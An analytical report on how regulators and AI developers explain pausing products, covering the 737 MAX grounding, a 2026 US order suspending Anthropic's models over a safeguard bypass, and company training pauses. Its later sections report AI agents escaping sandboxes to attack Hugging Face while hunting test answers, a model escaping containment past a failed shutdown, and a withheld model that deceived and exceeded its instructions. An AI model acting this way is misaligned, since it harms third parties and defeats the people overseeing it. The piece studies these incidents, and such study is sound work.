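Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and the EU, the UK and many others followed. The FAA let it keep flying. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, explained on 12 March that the agency's review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", and that no other authority had supplied data that would justify doing so.

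The FAA grounded the model on 13 March, hours after Canada did. It cited evidence from the crash site and newly refined satellite data, which suggested that the two flights had behaved similarly. The grounding was consistent with Elwell's explanation the day before, because he had said what evidence was missing and the agency acted when it arrived. If the FAA had only insisted that the aircraft was safe, it would have had to contradict itself.

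But the explanation left out an estimate the public needed. Soon after the first crash, the FAA had calculated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody repaired it. It had ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault, and was waiting for Boeing to change the software. The FAA may have thought the instructions to pilots were enough for the time being, but the public couldn't question that judgment in March because the estimate was not published until December 2019, when a congressional committee released it.

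There is less evidence about what passengers thought than for the vaccines, but other regulators clearly lost confidence in the FAA. They had usually accepted its approval of American aircraft with limited checks of their own. This time the European regulator did its own review and test flights, and let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

### Do precautionary stops breed indifference?

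Agencies that act on early evidence will sometimes stop something safe, and people may then take the next stop less seriously. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have mostly studied it in weather warnings. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants used a computer's advice to decide whether to salt icy roads. For some participants, 29 of the computer's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, and for others, 38 of 56 were. Those who received more false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often, though the effect was moderate.

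Real towns show the same pattern. In Carnation, Washington, dam-failure sirens have repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

Trust after a false alarm seems to depend a good deal on whether people understand why the alarm was raised. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina coastal residents who had been ordered to evacuate for hurricanes that then struck elsewhere, and found little sign that this made them ignore later orders. Residents could watch the storm's track on television and see why officials had worried. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism after a false alarm, but notes that warnings of hazards with many false alarms become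 less effective over time. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance of ice is not wrong when the road stays dry, and participants in the road-salting experiment who also saw the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

A regulator that lifts a stop after finding no danger should explain what it saw at the time, why that justified stopping, and what ruled the danger out. If it says only that the product is safe, people are left to conclude that the stop was a mistake. In the Johnson & Johnson pause, the danger proved real. Further clotting cases emerged, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another COVID-19 vaccine.

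Indifference is also less dangerous after a stop than after a warning. A siren or a recall fails if people ignore it, but passengers cannot board a grounded aircraft even if they no longer pay attention to groundings. Each vaccine survey covered only one suspension, so the surveys cannot show how people would react to repeated ones.

### What honest reasons cost and protect

An agency that names a danger should expect people to want the product less, and often they will be right to. Where alternatives exist, as with the COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, the drop in demand may mostly be limited to that product. But demand can stay low for years when an agency has to bring people back to the same product, or to one they cannot tell apart from it, as in Australia.

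In return for its candour, the agency is more likely to be believed when it later announces that the danger has passed or that another product is unsafe. Researchers have measured this benefit less thoroughly than the cost of candour. The closest to a direct test is an experiment by Stedtnitz and colleagues, which used an invented vaccine. Experiments by Petersen, Bor and colleagues strengthen the case for candour, because vague reassurance did not win the approval that officials hoped to protect.

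## What happened when the US government ordered two AI models suspended?

The agencies that paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine announced the pause themselves and published the number of cases. When the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models on 12 June 2026, it wrote privately to their developer, Anthropic, and the public learned of the order from Anthropic. Officials explained it over the following days, largely through a social media post and anonymous briefings. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July, but by then politicians in several countries were arguing that they could not depend on American models.

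### One model with two levels of protection

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations find and repair flaws in their software before hackers do. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. They also blocked many harmless requests as a margin of safety.

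Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it is contesting in court. Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations for Glasswing, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even before Fable came out, the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls.

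On 2 June President Trump had signed Executive Order 14,409, which invites developers to voluntarily give the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release. According to a clause Perez quotes, nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. Anthropic and its competitors therefore had little reason to expect a compulsory licence ten days later.

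### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way past some of its safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws that it should have declined to look for and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's.

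The two sides describe Friday differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not elaborate. These accounts could both be true, since officials could have talked with the company for hours and then surprised it with the deadline. Even by the government's account, it warned Anthropic about this problem less than two days before acting.

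The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence, and News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

A rule about foreigners ended access for Americans too because export law also applies to foreigners inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to identify every user who was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including its own engineers. It had no reliable way to do that, so it withdrew the models from everybody. The R Street Institute,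 a free-market think tank, notes that people sign up for such services with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Officials had been asking Anthropic to take Fable down that day, so they could presumably accept this outcome.

### The reasons in the order they appeared

Lutnick did give a legal ground in the letter. He claimed an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use or obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But he was restating the test in the export rules as a conclusion, without explaining what the government had found. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he never specified which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and that he cited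 a rule about certain countries to restrict people from every country. The restriction would last "until further notice".

The letter did not become public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, so for four days most people relied on other accounts. The first was Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted on the Friday night. The company complained that the letter lacked specific details and that it had received only verbal evidence. It understood the government's concern to be a bypass, which it argued was minor. People therefore first read the government's supposed reason alongside a rebuttal from the company contesting the order.

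David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, gave the administration's version on X on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the government reluctantly imposed the controls. He said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return as soon as possible.

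A second explanation appeared the same day. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He cited an unnamed source and could not establish which group it was or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the bypass and the controls.

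By Sunday, the administration was also criticising Anthropic's attitude. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the concerns. On Monday, officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, even though the order's scheme was voluntary. Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable.

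Within three days, people outside the government could assemble something close to a full reason: a finding (the bypass), a rule (the risk of foreign military use), an argument for the remedy (Amodei had refused a milder one) and a condition for lifting it (a repair). But the pieces came from different people, some of them anonymous, and did not fit together well. Lutnick did not argue in his letter that a foreign intelligence service might well use a bypass, which would have connected the finding to the rule. The complaint about recklessness did not strengthen the case either, because a company's rudeness does not make its product more dangerous.

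Officials gave another explanation in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, testified to a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said that it rested on the government's own assessment of how risky it would be to let the model spread. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised the issue with the White House. He said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does its work on assessing models. Both explanations may be true, because a call can prompt a decision that rests on an earlier evaluation. But Kessler did not describe what the evaluation had found, and Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested Fable's original and new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department must have acted on some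 other danger, which Kessler didn't identify.

### What each side claims

Senior administration officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them, according to a 13 June Politico report recounted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. The White House also says it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over the foreign firm's access to Mythos. A source familiar with the White House's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first responded to the bypass by saying that it was "not a real issue" and that the company would do nothing. On this account, Anthropic had publicly warned about its model's hacking skills but dismissed a partner's evidence that the protections could fail.

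Anthropic argues that the bypass was too trivial to justify a recall. It says the government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it probe Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and none had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The Amazon technique, according to Anthropic, had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find, and most or all of them were already known. Anthropic also argues that no developer can yet make a model impossible to bypass, so recalling models for narrow bypasses would halt every new release in the industry. A source close to the company denies that Anthropic refused to resolve the issue.

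Much of this disagreement is about what a bypass proves. Anthropic focused on how little this technique had extracted, while the administration seems to have focused on the great deal the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. Someone could accept every fact in Anthropic's statement and still worry that a tester had got past the classifiers within three days of release. Officials could have explained this concern in two sentences without describing the technique.

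Anthropic later tested the bypass against other models. Many weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried could write the same demonstration code, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but some outsiders reached a similar view. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the information Fable gave was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. The published evidence therefore favours Anthropic on how serious the bypass was, partly because the government published so little.

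### Three separate complaints

Critics objected that the government hadn't explained the order, that the law didn't allow it, and that it singled out one company. Many made all three objections, but a good explanation would have answered only the first.

R Street criticised the government for acting with no published criteria and no notice. On 18 June, six days after the shutdown, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, listed in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked for the factual basis of the claim about military intelligence, the technical evaluations behind it, and the name of whoever could restore access. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and what the department would need to see before lifting the order. These requests are close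 to the four parts of a full reason.

**Legal authority.** Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued before the letter was public that the government had a "facially plausible" legal framework. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether remote use of a model counts as an export. Companies have not traditionally needed a licence to let foreigners use software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that members thought the law did not already cover it.

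The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* is more sceptical. Inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Fable users read the model's answers without seeing its weights or code. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model by training another on a huge number of its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. The essay argues in response that finished software is exempt from the deemed-export rule even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June.

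More candour could not have cured this problem.

The Cato Institute argues that the rule of law requires officials to treat like cases alike, so if advanced hacking ability justified the order, other developers should have received letters too. Nolan reports that an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level of capability, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. That is a proper reason to single out one developer, and outsiders could test it if the government published the capability level. *The Shift*, from the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, complains that the government did not.

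Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave critics another explanation, retaliation, when he celebrated the order and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Sacks insisted that the order had nothing to do with that quarrel. Nobody outside the government can tell whether Sacks was right, but people would have been much less likely to suspect retaliation if the government had published a threshold that Mythos exceeded and its rivals did not.

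### The case for acting first

The government had good reasons to move quickly. Fable was already public, with hundreds of millions of users according to Anthropic, and nobody can take back help that a model has given to an attacker. If officials believed on Friday that the safeguards were failing, waiting a week for a hearing would have meant accepting that risk for a week. Amodei had himself argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, so the two sides agreed on the principle. Even the blogger thezvi, a scathing critic of the order, writes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the White House should get some deference when it asserts an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked.

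There were also good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing the technique would have let anyone learn it, and a suspicion about Chinese access might have rested on intelligence sources. The bureau used an "is informed" letter, which it sends confidentially to individual companies and which takes effect without the usual public rulemaking.

Doubts about the safeguards were reasonable too. AI Village, a group of security researchers who opposed the order, has helped run public events where people try to break such safeguards. In *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), the group agrees with Lutnick that determined attackers can get past the safeguards and that they offer limited protection in the long run. It objects that this is true of every large language model, so it would be inconsistent for the government to demand perfection from only one.

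These arguments justify a sudden order with a short explanation, but not the explanation officials gave. Sacks posted about the bypass on X the next day without disclosing how it worked, so the department could have put the same facts in a public notice on Friday evening. The need for speed had also passed once both models were offline, yet officials did not publish their evidence or criteria for lifting the order in the following days.

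The order also had a downside for safety. AI Village argues that many independent and open-source developers rely on coding models to repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and that the order took away two of the best. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

### How access came back

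Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that otherwise the company might need to change its attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Engineers could not have worked towards either condition. Italy's data protection authority also set no conditions for lifting its ban when it blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but it published nine within 12 days.

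Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and letting the company give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a set of American organisations (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, which has more safeguards. That order makes sense if the government was worried about who could use the models rather than what each would refuse. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

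Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so users get more refusals. Blocking one technique doesn't make a model impossible to bypass, so officials must have dropped that demand or never quite made it. Perez praises the restoration for being staged and conditional on evidence, which hardly any AI laws provide for. But users could find out what the condition was only after Anthropic had met it.

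### Obeyed at once and still disputed

Anthropic obeyed the order within five hours, but this doesn't show that the order had legitimacy, because the company faced criminal penalties and its customers had no choice. Anthropic called the order a probable misunderstanding the same night.

Opposition was strongest abroad, where people had lost access because of their nationality and had no vote in the matter. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised a new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare, which expects the loss of trust among users worldwide to be hard to repair. Better reasons would have helped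 only partly, because Philippe objects to depending on a foreign government at all, however well it explains itself. A clear threshold could still have let foreign customers estimate how often such suspensions might happen.

There is little evidence of what the American public thought. The nearest poll, of 1,976 adults, is from 25 February, during the Pentagon dispute. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 47 per cent considered penalising Anthropic to be government overreach, while 29 per cent thought it necessary for national security. It also reports that 45 per cent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply and 35 per cent supported it. Those questions were about a company that refused to help the military, and people might have had less sympathy for one that refused to withdraw a product with a safety fault.

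### A scale for bypasses, and a warning to other developers

Developers and governments had no agreed method for judging how serious a bypass was, so in June each side used its own. Anthropic proposed a scale when it announced Fable's return. The scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, scores a bypass on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
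|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even an expert |
| Breadth | It works only for a narrow target | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

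The scale would have given both sides something more precise to argue about than whether the bypass was "real". By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. That is also a reason to be cautious about the scale, which Anthropic proposed just after losing access to its own product over such a dispute. An official worried about what the model might do next could reasonably want a criterion for how dangerous the underlying model is. In its June announcement, Anthropic described a response only to the most severe bypasses, saying it would start adding preliminary safeguards as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It did not propose the missing threshold, a score at which a government should stop a model.

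Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It will report significant bypasses quickly and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also launched a programme for outside researchers to submit bypasses of Fable. These commitments address a concern raised by Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, that the order would discourage developers from being open with the government. Developers might still hesitate, because a report from Amazon, a friendly investor, set off the shutdown.

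The government soon asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of concerns about cybersecurity. OpenAI agreed under protest in late June and released the model generally on 9 July. This intervention was much gentler than the one against Anthropic because nobody lost a service they were using. The government relied on agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 with the body that became CAISI. Officials had extended these agreements to Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026.

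Those agreements and the executive order are still voluntary, but developers have less freedom to refuse than they had in May. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He expected the government to write more rules for frontier releases, though he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Until such rules exist, a developer asked to delay a model has to guess what would lead the government to order the delay.

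## How have AI companies explained pausing their own models?

When the US government suspended Anthropic's models, Anthropic could dispute the government's reasons. A developer that pauses its own model has to give the reasons itself, and it usually holds all the evidence for them. Outsiders can still judge its explanation by when the company disclosed the pause, what finding it cited, how precisely it described what had stopped, and what it said would end the pause.

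### Two early rollbacks and a removal

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, after users got it to draw German soldiers of the Nazi era as Black and Asian. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned but gave no date. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said he hoped to restore it within weeks, but it took six months.

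OpenAI gave two explanations for withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The update had made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and the company began rolling it back within days. On 29 April it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it added that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. It also admitted launching the update although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The second explanation was consistent with the first, so readers didn't have to choose between them.

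That August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and dropped older models, including GPT-4o itself, from ChatGPT's menu without notice, to simplify the product and not as a safety measure. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest and found that some users had built the model into their work, while others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai concluded that taking away their choice turned these private complaints into a collective protest about rights. People who post are presumably angrier than those who don't, but a company that withdraws a popular model for safety should expect the same attachment, and evidence of danger would not by itself console people who feel they have lost a companion.

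### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the pauses in 2026 followed security failures during testing, and the worst happened in July. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) worked on the problems in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. These sandboxes were meant to have no access to the open internet. To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use.

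According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited a tool the sandboxes used to install software, and through it they reached the internet and left one another messages. METR (2026), an evaluation group that investigated with the non-profit Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

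The agents were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, and 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the board came from that group. Agents used login credentials left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain limited private data. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the marking software to check their method too. The software did not check it, so they gained nothing from the break-in.

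Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Its full report, on 26 August, included embarrassing facts. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what that meant. OpenAI also calculated that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

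### Five pauses in two months

Between 7 August and 28 September, OpenAI disclosed four decisions to slow, halt or withhold its models, and Anthropic disclosed a set of pauses of its own. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra and planned GPT-6.1 Astra as its successor.

| Pause | When the company disclosed it | Finding | What stopped | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra | 7 August, the day after the finding | Astra might have "critical" hacking ability | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Meeting the controls |
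| OpenAI's two-week halt | 18 August, after it had ended | The Hugging Face break-in and the Astra finding | Some training of models meant for release; the largest planned run for longer | More evidence that models behave as intended |
| Anthropic's pauses | 1 September, after most had ended | Unauthorised actions by its agents during tests | Hacking tests of unreleased models; riskier training environments | Manual review or better monitoring |
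| OpenAI's September halt | 25 September, five days after the escape | A model got out of a restricted environment | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Proven repairs and further attack tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | 28 September, after a newspaper report | Deception, and exceeding instructions | One planned release | None for this version |

OpenAI's explanation of the Astra slowdown came fastest. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical ability. It listed the new controls, such as isolated test environments and tighter protection of the model's weights, and paused whatever did not yet meet them. The list therefore defined both what had stopped and what would let it resume. But OpenAI did not indicate how much of Astra's development had stopped,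 and its statement would have fitted a halt to either 5 or 80 per cent of the work.

### Why did OpenAI halt training for two weeks?

OpenAI (2026), in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, described pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Engineers used the time to secure the research systems and extend monitoring. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Other research and work on customer products continued, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies".

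The reasons for the halt were less clear. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed its slower pace to both the break-in and the Astra finding, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt after the incident to harden its training systems. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the halt in July. If it began then, the Astra finding of 6 August can't have prompted it. By Gardner's test, the break-in would be the justification and Astra only a reason added later. OpenAI did not publish the halt's dates, and a start date would have settled this. It may have preferred the broader account because the Astra finding, unlike the break-in, made it look careful.

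Forlini also noted that much was still missing on 18 August, including what OpenAI had asked its agents to do and whether it knew at the time that they were attacking other companies. Without those facts, she wrote, it was hard to judge whether the new safeguards were adequate. OpenAI published many of them in its full report eight days later, after it had already announced the safeguards.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and disclosed this on 1 September. It had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding, and it then reported that the new safety and security requirements were in place. Outsiders could not have predicted the restart date from the August statement, because OpenAI had not said how much evidence would be enough.

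### Anthropic's late disclosure

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic published a 186-page report on 14 August and said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Two and a half weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some work.

Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. According to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards*, one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic stopped outside testers' hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

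Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports the company's explanation that the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. That explanation connects the remedy to the unauthorized actions. Anthropic also made clear that some high-risk environments would stay paused until it had reviewed them by hand or updated their monitoring. The timing weakened the explanation, because some of the pauses were probably in force when Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause. The two positions are compatible, since pausing a few environments is different from pausing a model, but Anthropic left readers to work that out afterwards.

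### A second halt and a cancelled release

On 20 September an unreleased OpenAI model found a gap in the filter that kept it offline and used the gap to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Because OpenAI had published this time limit, outsiders could see how far short its response fell.

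OpenAI announced the halt on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Condon's report for the Associated Press linked the halt to the agents' actions on those websites, but OpenAI's incident report linked it to the escape. If an organisation publishes several pieces of bad news on one day, its announcement of a halt should say which of them caused it, or journalists will pick the most striking.

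The end of this halt was easier to follow than the others. OpenAI had said it would validate its repairs, run more adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately attack the system, and retrain the model from scratch. On 23 October it announced that training had resumed with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI described using its strongest models to attack the new defences, and reported ways they had found to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. When a company publishes the weaknesses its test found, people have more reason to believe that it ran the test.

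The *Wall Street Journal* reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI announced it, so OpenAI lost the advantage of speaking first. It confirmed the news the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. A tendency to exceed instructions is more dangerous in such a model, so Jain's finding explained the decision well. But she did not say what standard the model had to meet or how far short it fell.

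### How critics and staff reacted

Many AI safety specialists approved of the pauses. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the August slowdown a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for an earlier pause in the internal use of a model and for describing it in detail, but argued that monitoring does not fix a model that gets around its instructions.

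More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who wondered whether the pauses were a success for the letter and said that next time companies should act before "any absurd loss of control events". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions.

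Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with OpenAI's decision but argued that a private company with strong financial reasons to release a model should not decide whether it is safe for the public. He also noted that OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data in June and that the company did not tell Australian officials until September. A fuller explanation would not have answered his objection to OpenAI's authority, or Karpf's complaint about Anthropic. These reactions come from people who follow AI closely. Most customers lost nothing in a training pause and had little reason to form an opinion.

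### Is a safety pause marketing?

A company that calls its model dangerously capable is also advertising it. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems without human help. Four weeks later it released the model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said people might come to see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the warning was meant as publicity, though a sincere finding could have served as publicity too.

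Marketing explains some of the pauses much better than others, and it is a poor explanation when a company publishes a finding that harms its sales. Buyers may admire a model that hacks too well, but few want an assistant that deceives them, and a shutdown system that fails appeals to nobody. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson notes that users promised to switch to Anthropic and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. By OpenAI's own estimate, its new monitoring also takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

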